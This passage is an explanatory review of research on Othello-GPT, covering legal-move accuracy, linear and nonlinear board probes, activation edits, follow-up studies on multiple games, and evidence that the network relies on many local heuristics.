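They then tested each version on games it had not seen and checked, at every step, whether the move it rated most probable was legal. The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, the version trained on championship games 5.17 per cent, and an untrained network 93.29 per cent. The test is lenient in that the network has to find only one legal move at each step, not all of them.

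The championship version's much higher error rate puzzled readers on LessWrong, a forum with many members interested in AI. A user called gjm, who summarized the paper there in *Large language models learn to represent the world* (2023), first guessed that the network was too small to learn both the rules and good strategy. Another user, Vaniver, suggested that experts rarely play some legal moves, so the network might learn slightly different rules. A third, who had worked on a chess-playing version of GPT-2, pointed out that the network has to reconstruct the position from the list of moves for every prediction, so even if it had learned the rules perfectly, it could still apply them to the wrong position.

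In the end gjm favoured the simpler explanation that the championship version had been trained on far fewer games. The random set was almost 180 times as large. Training a network on a random set the size of the championship set would have tested this, but Li and colleagues did not report doing so.

### Removing one of the four openings

To find out whether Othello-GPT was only repeating memorized games, Li and colleagues trained it on a different set of 20 million random games, none of which opened with C5 (C4 in some accounts, which label the board in mirror image). Because the board is symmetrical, this removed a quarter of all possible games. The network still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time. It had never seen a sequence beginning with C5, so it could not have been reciting one. Freeborn rightly concludes that the test rules out recall of previously seen continuations.

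But an unseen sequence can lead to a board that the network has met before. Here is the shortest kind of case:

| | Withheld game: C5, C6, D6 | Permitted game: D6, C6, C5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black's first move | C5 turns D5 black | D6 turns D5 black |
| White's reply | C6 turns D5 white | C6 turns D5 white |
| Black's second move | D6 turns D5 black | C5 turns D5 black |
| Black discs | C5, D4, D5, D6, E5 | C5, D4, D5, D6, E5 |
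| White discs | C6, E4 | C6, E4 |

From here, any continuation that is legal in one game is legal in the other. A network that had learned which moves tend to follow the permitted sequence could therefore do well on the withheld one, if it treated the two as equivalent.

Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the remaining games may include some of the test boards. They answer that they wanted to prevent memorization of the input, and that the network receives only moves, never boards. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of rote repetition. It also suggests a stronger reply. To recognize a familiar board from an unfamiliar list of moves, the network must already have turned two different lists into the same internal state, which is some evidence that it tracks the board.

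That reply is only partly convincing, because the shared state need not be a board. Both lists in the example contain the same three moves by the same players, so a network that ignored move order would treat them alike without representing the colour of any disc. Ignoring order fails in other games, such as the pair that differ on D5, so it cannot explain an error rate of 0.02 per cent. But it could explain some of the overlap between withheld and permitted games.

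The error rate also implies that the network found legal moves on some boards that no training game contained. In *Large language models learn to represent the world*, gjm reads the 0.02 per cent as an average over games with all four openings. About a quarter of those games would open with C5, so their error rate could be at most about 0.08 per cent. If the network's first choice after C5 had been illegal, it would have made the same mistake in every one of these games. A full game has about 60 moves, so that mistake alone would have raised their error rate to about 1.7 per cent. The network's first choice after C5 must therefore have been legal, although no other opening produces that board.

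However, the new board closely resembles a familiar one. After C5, White's legal replies are C4, C6 and E6, the same three as after D6, which was a common opening in the training games. A network that handled C5 as it had learned to handle D6 would have chosen correctly. Local rules could also carry over to the new board, and *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found evidence that the network uses many such rules to compute the board.

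Repeated boards probably become rare as a game goes on. Li and colleagues did not count how many test boards also appeared in training, but *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) reports such a count for MAV, a language model that plays chess. About 10 per cent of the positions in MAV's evaluation were also in its training data, but almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 were. If random Othello games are similar, memorizing whole boards explains very little of Othello-GPT's success in the middle of the game.

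### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues next trained 64 probes, one for each square, to tell from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 52.95 per cent of the time. (A footnote gives 47 per cent, but an average position has slightly more full squares than empty ones, so that looks like the share of correct answers.)

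They tried linear probes and then nonlinear ones with one hidden layer. These are the percentages of squares that the probes got wrong at each of the network's eight layers:

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship games | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship games | Nonlinear, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
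| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes were not much better on trained networks than on an untrained one, and their error rate never fell below 20 per cent. The nonlinear probes did far better. At the seventh layer of the network trained on random games, they misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, or roughly one per board. Li and colleagues ran the experiment 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviations were no larger than 0.1 percentage points.

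Li et al. (2023) concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that linear probes worked well when trained to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move.

A nonlinear probe can do some computation itself, so it might have computed the board from moves that the network merely stored. The untrained network is a partial check on this. Its activations also carry information about the moves, but the same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong. However, the trained network may store the moves in a tidier form than the untrained one, which would make the board easier for a probe to compute. A probe trained directly on the list of moves would have been a stricter comparison.

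The differences between layers are better evidence that the network, rather than the probe, computes the board state. In the random-games network, the error rate falls from 11.3 per cent at the first layer to 1.7 per cent at the seventh. The moves are available from the start, so if the probe did all the computing, there would be no obvious reason for the error rate to fall with depth. The results are consistent with a network that builds up the board over several layers. The error rate rises at the eighth layer, which may reflect a shift from representing the board to choosing the next move.

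The match with the real board is imperfect. Probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had been in their current state for a while, but not for too long. Li and colleagues infer that the network is uncertain about a square for some time around a change and later loses some of the information. On a real board, a disc changes colour at once and keeps that colour until another move flips it.

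The championship version's board was also less accurate, with an error rate of 9.4 per cent at best. This fits the suggestion that the network makes illegal moves because it gets the board wrong, but doesn't establish it, because having fewer training games could have made the network worse at both tracking the board and making legal moves.

The probes also contain a rough layout of the board. Each probe gives a list of numbers for its square, and Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient shows these lists reduced to three dimensions. Neighbouring squares form a curved grid, like a cloth draped over a ball. An untrained network gives a jumbled version of the grid, so some of the pattern probably comes from correlations between moves rather than from anything the network has learned.

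### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board that the probes decode. They changed the activations until the probes decoded a board that differed by one square, for example with E6 black instead of white, and checked whether the network then predicted moves that were legal on the new board.

Training a probe normally means adjusting its parameters θ so that its answer p_θ(x) moves closer to the true board. For an edit, Li and colleagues kept θ fixed and adjusted the activations x instead:

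x′ ← x − α · ∂L(p_θ(x), B′)/∂x

Here B′ is the board the probe should report after the edit, L measures how far the probe's output is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. The derivative points in the direction that increases L fastest, so subtracting it moves the activations towards ones that the probe classifies as B′. The formula doesn't use the rules of Othello or the network's output, so if the predicted moves fit the new board, the later layers are responding to the edited information.

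Editing one layer was usually not enough, because Li and colleagues changed only the activations at the latest move, and attention could still bring in information about the original board from earlier moves. In one case they changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but the probe at the next layer decoded the old colour again. The change lasted only after they repeated the edit at later layers. They got the best results by editing every layer from the fourth to the last. Starting earlier disturbed layers where the network's representation of the board was not yet reliable. If they started very late, the probes decoded the new board, but too little computation remained for the predicted moves to change to match it.

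They tested this on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. The essay's example of an unreachable board has two disconnected blocks of discs, which can't occur because every new disc in Othello must touch an opposing one. For each edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones.

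Every illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one, so each such mistake counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the network found every legal move on at least 94 per cent of the reachable boards. It did so on at least 97 per cent of the unreachable boards. Finding every legal move is harder than finding one, but the scoring uses the correct value of N, so it does not test whether the network puts the cutoff between legal and illegal moves in the right place. Li and colleagues also compared the network's probabilities with an even spread over all the legal moves, and saw a similar trend.

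The network cannot have memorized the unreachable boards, because no sequence of moves produces them. But each differs from the board before the edit by only one square, so local rules about familiar rows could still explain its predictions.

The essay in The Gradient goes further than the experiment supports when it describes the later layers as predicting solely from the edited activations, without unwanted influence from the original moves. The experimenters had to repeat the edits to override that influence, which shows that it was still present.

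### Could the probes be reading legal moves?

In the same LessWrong post, gjm raised an objection to the experiment and said the objection might be right. In most positions, the legal moves give a good idea of what the board looks like, so a network that computes which moves are legal contains enough information for a probe to reconstruct much of the board. On this view, editing the "board" only edits the network's list of legal moves, and the network would be expected to choose from the new list. The probes and interventions would then add little to the evidence from its legal play.

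The probes must be picking up more than the list of legal moves, because that list doesn't determine enough of the board. When 20 squares are empty, there are at most 2²⁰ possible lists of legal moves, or about a million. The discs on the other 44 squares could be coloured in 2⁴⁴ ways, or about 18 trillion. Legal play rules out many of these but still leaves far more than a million. About a third of the positions in a full game have 20 or fewer empty squares, so probes that did badly on them could not have averaged an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

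The edits that started at too late a layer are further evidence against the objection. After these edits, the probes' readings showed the new board, but the predicted moves did not fully change to match it. If the probes had been reading a list of legal moves, changing that list just before the output should have been the easiest way to change the predictions. Instead, the network needed several more layers to get from the edited information to the moves, as one would expect if that information was about the discs.

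The network could still be representing something narrower than a board, such as which short lines of discs allow a move. gjm suggested checking whether the probes do better in positions where the legal moves reveal more of the board, but noted that the result would be hard to interpret if the network works better early in the game.

### Which squares matter for a move

The same kind of edit can show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues took the network's most probable move, flipped the represented state of one square at a time and recorded how much the move's probability fell. They drew the results as a coloured board, which they called a latent saliency map.

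For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. They held the trapped disc next to the new one and the player's own disc at the far end of the line. When a move traps two discs in a row, only the nearer one shows up on the map. This is correct, because if the farther disc changed to the player's colour, the nearer one would still be trapped and the move would still be legal. When a move traps discs along two separate lines, the method may miss both, because removing either one leaves the move legal.

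The championship network's maps were less tidy. The squares that made the move legal usually mattered, but so did many others, presumably because experts consider the whole position. Its predictions seem to have depended on more of the board than those of the random-games network. This complicates a reader's comment on *Actually Othello-GPT has a linear emergent world*, Neel Nanda's post about his follow-up experiments. The reader argued that a system trained to play well may discard the parts of the board it does not need, as a database of perfect chess endgames can give the best move without containing any concepts of chess. That may be true of a system trained to win, but Li and colleagues trained the championship network to predict human moves.

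### First reactions

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, selected *Emergent World Representations* for an oral presentation in 2023. ICLR accepted 1,575 of the 4,955 papers submitted that year and chose 91 for oral presentations, according to Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*.

Early press coverage was positive but fairly careful. The Decoder's *Stochastic parrot or world model?* said the experiment showed that GPT models could learn world models and use them to make predictions, but warned that moving from a game board to natural language would be difficult. It suggested that if the results held for large language models, people should place those models somewhere between stochastic parrots and real crows. Kenneth Li's own essay acknowledges the difficulty, noting that the board in Othello summarizes everything in the list of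 moves that matters for the next one, whereas researchers know at best a small part of the world model behind a real language model.

*Against LLM reductionism*, a March 2023 essay that links to gjm's post, generalizes more readily. It argues that large language models can contain and use representations of the world similar to our own. In a later review of the post, gjm stayed closer to the experiment, concluding that even quite small transformers can build internal models that go beyond pushing symbols around. gjm also admitted that they had not followed later work on the question.

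In the comments on Nanda's post, one reader found the result unsurprising because even much older word representations had captured some geography. The reader also thought the distinction between complicated statistics and a world model was artificial. Nanda disagreed, describing a world model as an actual algorithm with causal links and moving parts. He expected it to generalize differently from a memorized table of which word follows which.

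Another reader had doubted that text could teach a model about the world, because many possible worlds could have produced the same text, but became slightly more optimistic after the Othello result. Nanda considered the experiment very clear evidence that a network *can* form a world model, and treated how often this happens in practice as a separate question. He also pointed out that Othello-GPT only has to predict the next move, so it can devote much of its capacity to representing the board.

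## Later tests of the Othello board representation

Li and colleagues trained nonlinear probes to output the board, and the probes reached 98 per cent accuracy. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell objects that the probes might have computed the board themselves from a compressed copy of the moves.

A linear probe would be better evidence, because a weighted sum of activations cannot work out the board by playing through the moves and flipping the discs. But the linear probes in the original study got more than a fifth of the squares wrong. Either the network stored the board in a form that linear probes could not read, or the nonlinear probes were computing much of the board themselves.

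### Mine and theirs instead of black and white

Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the same network to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The probes' accuracy rose from 90.9 per cent at the earliest point they measured to about 99.5 per cent in the last few layers. Linear probes trained to tell whether each disc was black or white never got above 75 per cent.

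The choice of labels matters so much because a linear probe can only add, and translating one set of labels into the other requires multiplying by a value that represents whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The product m × t is then 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one.

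Now suppose the network stores m and t. A linear probe computes a sum am + bt + k, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1. The sums for these two cases add up to 2k, so k must be positive. A disc is white when m and t have opposite signs. Those two sums also add up to 2k, so k must be negative. No choice of a, b and k satisfies both conditions.

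A probe with a hidden layer can combine m and t to get a square's color, and Nanda suspected that the original nonlinear probes had learned to do this. If so, Mitchell was right that the probes did some of the computation, but only one small step for each square, not the reconstruction of a whole game. This explanation also implies that a linear probe should be able to read black and white when the same player is always about to move, because t is then constant, and Nanda found that it could.

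It also explains the 75 per cent accuracy. A linear probe can identify the empty squares under either set of labels, and nearly half the squares are empty. If it guessed the colour of every disc at random, it would still be right about 74 per cent of the time overall.

The relative labels suit Othello because its rules are the same for both players. A network that represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" can find legal moves with one procedure, while a network that represented colours would need one for Black and another for White. The relative labels seem strange to someone watching the board, however. An uncaptured disc switches between "mine" and "theirs" with every move, while a captured disc keeps its label because it changes colour just as the turn passes to the other player.

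Each layer of the network carries out attention through several units called heads. Some heads also follow the alternation of turns, drawing only on earlier moves by the player about to move or only on the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which also found the linear code, reports that a large share of Othello-GPT's heads work this way and that such heads appear even in a network with a single layer.

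### Steering with simple vectors

The linear probes also made it easier to edit the board. Li and colleagues had used repeated gradient steps to find activations that their nonlinear probe would classify as the new board. A procedure that powerful might push the network into a state unlike anything it normally produces. Nanda and colleagues simply added a vector:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, v is the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" at the chosen square, and α sets the strength of the edit. They added αv at several layers because editing too few did not change the predictions enough.

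They tested this on 1,000 positions and counted errors as Li and colleagues had. Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors against the legal moves on the altered board. The gradient method reduced this to 0.12 and the simple addition to 0.10. The later layers therefore respond to the same directions that the linear probe reads.

The linear result changed Mitchell's mind. She and some collaborators then tried to disprove it and failed, and she writes that she is still impressed. Her essay does not describe what they tried, so their failure is weaker evidence than a published replication would be.

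Published follow-ups have since added more support. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for a second copy of the board. A linear probe read the squares with 99.4 per cent accuracy. A new probe, trained after removing the directions the first one relied on, reached only 33 per cent. This is chance level for three equally common labels, but always answering "empty" would normally do better, so the exact figure is a little odd. The result still gives no sign of another linear copy, though a nonlinear one could exist.

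Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the probes for different squares are related. Linear probes use a separate direction for each of three labels on each of 64 squares, 192 in all, and their training does not relate the directions for E6 to those for its neighbour E7. Lee and colleagues built a probe that describes each square with 52 numbers and each label with two, and combines them in the same way for every square. It had 58 per cent as many parameters as the linear probes and, like them, reached 99 per cent accuracy.

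The descriptions it learned for the squares partly reproduce the board's layout. About 60 per cent of the squares with the most similar descriptions were neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their descriptions were. Lee and colleagues tested how much of this came from the game positions themselves by replacing the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, and the figure fell to 24 per cent. So some of the layout comes from patterns in the game positions, but the network's activations add a good deal more. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself keeps separate representations of squares and labels.

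### How accurate is a board without flips?

A probe can get many squares right without any information about captures. Garg measured how many by calculating an input-only floor from summaries of the moves. For each square, the richest summary recorded whether anyone had played there, which player, and how many moves ago. This amounts to a board on which discs never change colour.

On new random games, the best predictor given this summary was right about 80 per cent of the time when labelling squares black, white or empty, and 81 per cent when labelling them mine, theirs or empty. Always giving the most common answer would score 46 per cent. With only the position of the square and the number of moves played, the predictor scored 62 per cent. Much of the accuracy with the summary comes from empty squares, which can be identified directly from the list of moves. On squares that held a disc,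 predicting its colour from who placed it was right only 64 per cent of the time.

The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the linear probe with black/white labels, the formula gives:

U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.06 / 0.20 = −0.30

| Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom recovered |
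|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.74 | 0.80 | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.89 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 0.99 | 0.81 | 92% |

(Garg calculated the shares from unrounded scores.)

The negative value means that the linear black/white probe did worse than a predictor that never flips a disc, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network computes captures. Part of the shortfall comes from an uneven comparison, because the probe was linear but the predictor used to set the floor was nonlinear. With a linear predictor, the floor drops to 0.76 and the result becomes −0.07.

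Garg also trained linear probes on the summary and the activations together. Adding the activations left accuracy at 0.77 with black/white labels but raised it from 0.81 to 0.99 with mine/theirs labels.

Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than Li and colleagues, and treats the resulting scores as lower bounds, so the 45 per cent does not show that the nonlinear probes of 2022 recovered less than half of what captures add. Putting the original study's best accuracy of 98.3 per cent into the same formula gives a share of just over 90 per cent. The linear mine/theirs probe reached 99 per cent even with Garg's small training set, which suggests that the network's own format is much easier to read.

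These figures address Mitchell's objection more precisely than probe accuracy alone could. A linear probe cannot compute which discs flip, yet it recovers most of the information that only flipping can supply, so the network must have done most of that computation. However, a baseline that guessed at captures with a few rules of thumb would be more accurate, and the probe would then close a smaller share of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

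### Seven language models trained on Othello

The tests described above all used the original network or close copies of it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves, from the small GPT-2 to versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters. They tested each model with and without earlier training on ordinary text.

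When trained on nearly 24 million random games, every model had an illegal first choice less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With 20,000 games, the error rates were between 24 and 42 per cent. Earlier training on text did not meaningfully help the models, and with 20,000 random games it made six of the seven worse. When Yuan and Søgaard asked for two moves in a row, even the models trained on all the random games made errors in about 3 to 6 per cent of cases, though they almost never got a single move wrong.

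Yuan and Søgaard compared what the models had learned by running pairs of them on the same games and looking for the rotation that best lined up each pair's final activations. They then measured cosine similarity, which is 100 per cent when two vectors point in the same direction. Across seven pairs, the similarities ranged from 69 to 97 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for an Othello world model than either earlier study provided.

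That conclusion goes further than the method allows. A high similarity shows that two models represent games in a similar way, but not that the shared representation is of a board. Both models receive the same moves, so their activations could be similar because both record who played where. The method does not test whether the contents of a square can be read from the activations or edited.

The problem is worse because Yuan and Søgaard made these comparisons with versions trained on only 20,000 games, without earlier training on text. On random games, these models chose an illegal move between 27 and 38 per cent of the time, so what they had in common is very unlikely to have been an accurate representation of the board that they used well. Because they had not learned from text, the comparisons also provide little evidence about how language training affects a model's ability to play Othello.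 The study's best-supported result is that many model designs can learn to make legal moves.

Yuan and Søgaard also looked at which squares a model represents most similarly. In two examples, the square represented most like the model's top choice for the next move was next to it on the board. This fits the spatial layout that other researchers found in Othello-GPT, but two examples are weak evidence.

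### One network, two sets of rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. They used the same design as Othello-GPT and trained each network on 20 million games of each kind. Besides ordinary Othello, there were three variants:

- In *NoMidFlip*, a capture flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line.
- In *DelFlank*, a capture removes the trapped discs from the board, and players may move next to any of their own discs.
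- *Iago* is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

Linear probes could read the board in every game. In the network trained on ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, the probe directions for the two games were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. When Chawla and colleagues edited the board representation in one game, the other game's probe worked almost as well as the game's own. The network seems to use largely the same board representation for both games.

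Many lists of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The network handles these cases partly by representing a square differently in each game, with a larger difference for squares whose state differs more often between the games. It also computes a separate signal for which game is being played. Chawla and colleagues traced this signal to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers and tested it by steering it without changing the input moves. On moves legal in only one of the games, ordinary Othello's share of the probability was 48 per cent before steering, and steering could raise it to 68 per cent or lower it to 1 per cent.

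DelFlank gave a different result. A sequence of moves that is legal in both DelFlank and ordinary Othello quickly becomes very unlikely as a DelFlank game. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in both after ten moves. On sequences legal in both games, the DelFlank probe at the fifth layer identified only 67 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 99 per cent for the ordinary Othello probe. The network's representation of the board that was useful for prediction stayed accurate, while its representation of the other degraded. Steering an early layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77 per cent. The same network can therefore have a good or a poor model of a game depending on the moves it receives.

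Chawla and colleagues used the Iago network to test whether the representation depends on the names of the squares, which are the only difference between Iago and ordinary Othello. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03, but the similarity rose to 0.98 after a rotation. When they rotated the network's activations during an ordinary game, it predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, except when they applied the rotation at the last layer. The structure is clearly not tied to particular tokens. However, because the games are otherwise identical, a network that had learned the same solution twice, in separate sets of directions, could also produce this result.

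Chawla and colleagues found that even random directions reached a similarity of 0.68 after the best rotation. The lowest similarity that Yuan and Søgaard reported was 69 per cent, and their table has no random baseline. The two studies compare different quantities, so the 0.68 can't be applied directly to Yuan and Søgaard's results, but it shows how much similarity a rotation can create on its own.

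Chawla and colleagues tested only one small network design and only equal mixtures of two games. Their networks had trained on every set of rules in the tests. This leaves open one of Mitchell's remaining doubts: whether Othello-GPT's representation is abstract enough to adapt to a new situation, such as a ten-by-ten board.

### What survived and what changed

The original study's main claim has held up well. Othello-GPT computes the state of the board, including the effects of captures, and uses it to predict moves. Later work corrected the study's account of the format by showing that a linear probe can read the board when squares are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white", the labels Li and colleagues had used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes first the doubt about nonlinear probes and then the linear result.

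The board representation does not account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues compared the layers at which the correct board and the correct legal moves first appeared. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and more often towards the end. The pattern remained when they required only 90 per cent of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made a move legal. Yet editing the board representation in these later positions still worked, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. When few empty squares are left, the network seems to use both the board and some quicker way of finding legal moves. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, the board is a causal world model but probably not a causally complete one.

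Reading the board from a network's activations also reveals little about whether the network has learned how boards change. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) made this argument in *From States to Dynamics* and tested whether the activations reveal broken rules. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on a full square, capturing nothing and moving out of turn. This is less surprising than finding the board, because predicting legal moves already requires the network to tell them from illegal ones.

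Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did not test whether the network uses any of this information.

Nanda and colleagues had earlier found more direct evidence that the network represents changes to the board. Linear probes could detect which discs the latest move had flipped. When the "flipped" direction for one of those discs was subtracted, the network's predictions fit a board on which that disc had not changed, with an average of 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 for no edit. Editing the board representation itself gave a closer fit. The network therefore represents captures as well as their results, but it could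 be computing them with either one general procedure or a large collection of rules for particular squares.

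## Does Othello-GPT rely on many local rules?

Editing the board representation changes Othello-GPT's moves, so the network uses that representation. The edits don't show how it computes the board state from a list of moves, or how it gets from the board state to the legal moves. Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager took up both questions in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a July 2024 interim report on a project in a training programme under Neel Nanda. Their best guess was that the network adds up many independent rules, each about a small part of the board, and has no compact algorithm for Othello. They could not rule out that it has both.

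### How the network updates the board

Working out which squares are full is the easier job. Lin and colleagues found most of the machinery for it in layer 0, the first of the network's eight layers. The token for the latest move marks its own square as full, with help from a neuron dedicated to that square. One attention head fetches the previous move, and another fetches the move before it. They guessed that other heads cover the earlier moves. They saw this mechanism in all 50 games they examined, but did not check whether the network also has another one.

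Colours are harder. In the one rule they traced in detail, if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are both full, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The labels are relative to the player about to move, so "theirs" means the colour of the new disc on A4. A neuron in layer 1 makes the shift, and a neuron in layer 0 suppresses it if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves. The rule doesn't need to check whether D4 is full, because D4 is one of the four squares that hold a disc from the start.

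A disc on A4 often traps discs along its row, so the rule is a good bet. But it ignores the colours of the discs, which decide whether anything is trapped. Suppose Black has just played A4 and White is about to move:

| Row 4 before Black's move | What the move does to the row | Correct labels for B4, C4, D4 | Labels the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 white, D4 black | Turns B4 and C4 black | theirs, theirs, theirs | theirs, theirs, theirs |
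| B4 white, C4 black, D4 white | Turns B4 black | theirs, theirs, mine | theirs, theirs, theirs |
| B4 to E4 white, F4 empty | Nothing | mine, mine, mine | theirs, theirs, theirs |

In the last case, Black's move must have been legal because it trapped discs along some other line. When the rule is wrong about B4 or C4, the network reaches the right labels only in later layers. Lin and colleagues had the impression that other rules outweigh the mistaken one, though they call this part of their work anecdotal.

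They also used a linear probe to track the whole board through the network. The probe's reading for a square often moved towards a label and away again in layers 0 to 4, then settled around layer 5. A network that adds up many fallible rules would behave like this. But they trained the probe only on layer 6, and they note that training a new one for each layer might give somewhat different results. Some of the movement could occur because earlier layers store the board in slightly different directions.

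The evidence that Othello-GPT computes the board with a bag of heuristics consists of one well-traced rule and some suggestive readings, which is weak support for a claim about all 64 squares.

### From the board to the legal moves

The evidence about legal moves is much broader. Lin and colleagues define a board pattern as a line of discs that makes a particular move legal, and they count 1,036 of them. For instance, a player moving in a corner can trap one to six discs along the row, column or diagonal, which makes 18 patterns.

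The total seems slightly too high. Counting square by square gives 960 patterns for the 60 playable squares. The count reaches 1,036 only if you include the four centre squares, which are never empty.

The researchers treated each neuron as a detector that fires when its activation passes a threshold, and scored it with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is precision, the share of the neuron's firings that occur when one of its patterns is on the board. R is recall, the share of positions containing one of those patterns that make the neuron fire. A neuron that fired constantly would have perfect recall but poor precision. A score above 0.99 requires both precision and recall to be above 0.98.

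They only counted a neuron if all of its patterns made the same move legal. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99, and those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 per cent of all patterns. Including every neuron that scored above 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6 per cent. If these percentages are out of 1,036 patterns, some of which can't arise, the network covers about 81 and 98 per cent of those that can.

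Next, Lin and colleagues ablated (switched off) the neurons and tested each on games containing one of its patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5 per cent and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. In layer 7, it raised the probability of the matching move by 15 per cent. They think the layer 7 neurons lower the probabilities of moves so that all legal moves end up about equally likely, as in the random games the network trained on. The small effect in the middle layers suggests that no single neuron is responsible for a move.

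Some other neurons respond to the move number, regardless of which moves were played. Corners can't be legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal near the end, so the move number helps predict which moves are legal. Nobody has established how the network uses these neurons. If it uses them to predict moves, they are clear examples of heuristics, because the move number doesn't depend on where the discs are.

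In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Karvonen and Rager, now working with Aditya Singh and others, tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the true board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Trees with at most four questions in a row accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in each of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons throughout whole layers with the trees' predictions, but its performance fell sharply when they deleted the neurons instead.

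They also ran a more specific ablation. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make the move legal, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons for one pattern and compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other.

| Effect on the move's probability | Pattern whose neurons were off | Other pattern |
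|---|---|---|
| Average fall, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% of positions | 1.5% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 7.7% of positions | 0.8% |

The neurons are therefore partly specific to their patterns, more so for squares away from the centre. But even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a hundredth of its probability in over 92 per cent of positions. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of predicting moves that their method does not detect.

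Unlike the rule about A4, these rules take facts about the board as inputs, so they are evidence that the network uses its board representation. A neuron that fires only when one of its patterns is present is right about those cases, and the full list of patterns is the rule for legal moves in Othello, written out case by case. The A4 rule can be wrong, so the word "heuristic" fits it better than it fits these rules.

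### Would a compact algorithm look any different?

Lin and colleagues expected a compact algorithm to have a short description, such as a single procedure that flips trapped discs anywhere on the board. They report that the A4 rule does not generalize to other parts of the board. Readers who replied to the report questioned whether a transformer could have learned a much neater algorithm.

One reply was that Othello-GPT can't update the board as a person following a game does, by starting from the finished board after the previous move. Each layer can only use what earlier layers computed for previous moves. If the board is finished at layer 5, then layer 5 can't use the finished boards from previous moves, and by the time a later layer can use them, the current board is finished too.

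This rules out a single component that does all the flipping. To know which discs a move flips, the component would need to know their colours, which depend on its own earlier results. A full game can require about 60 updates in sequence, but the network has only eight layers, so it has to work from partly computed boards. The commenter suggested that one way to do this is to use rules that are probably right. Another reader, who had thought about the best design for such a network, reached a similar view.

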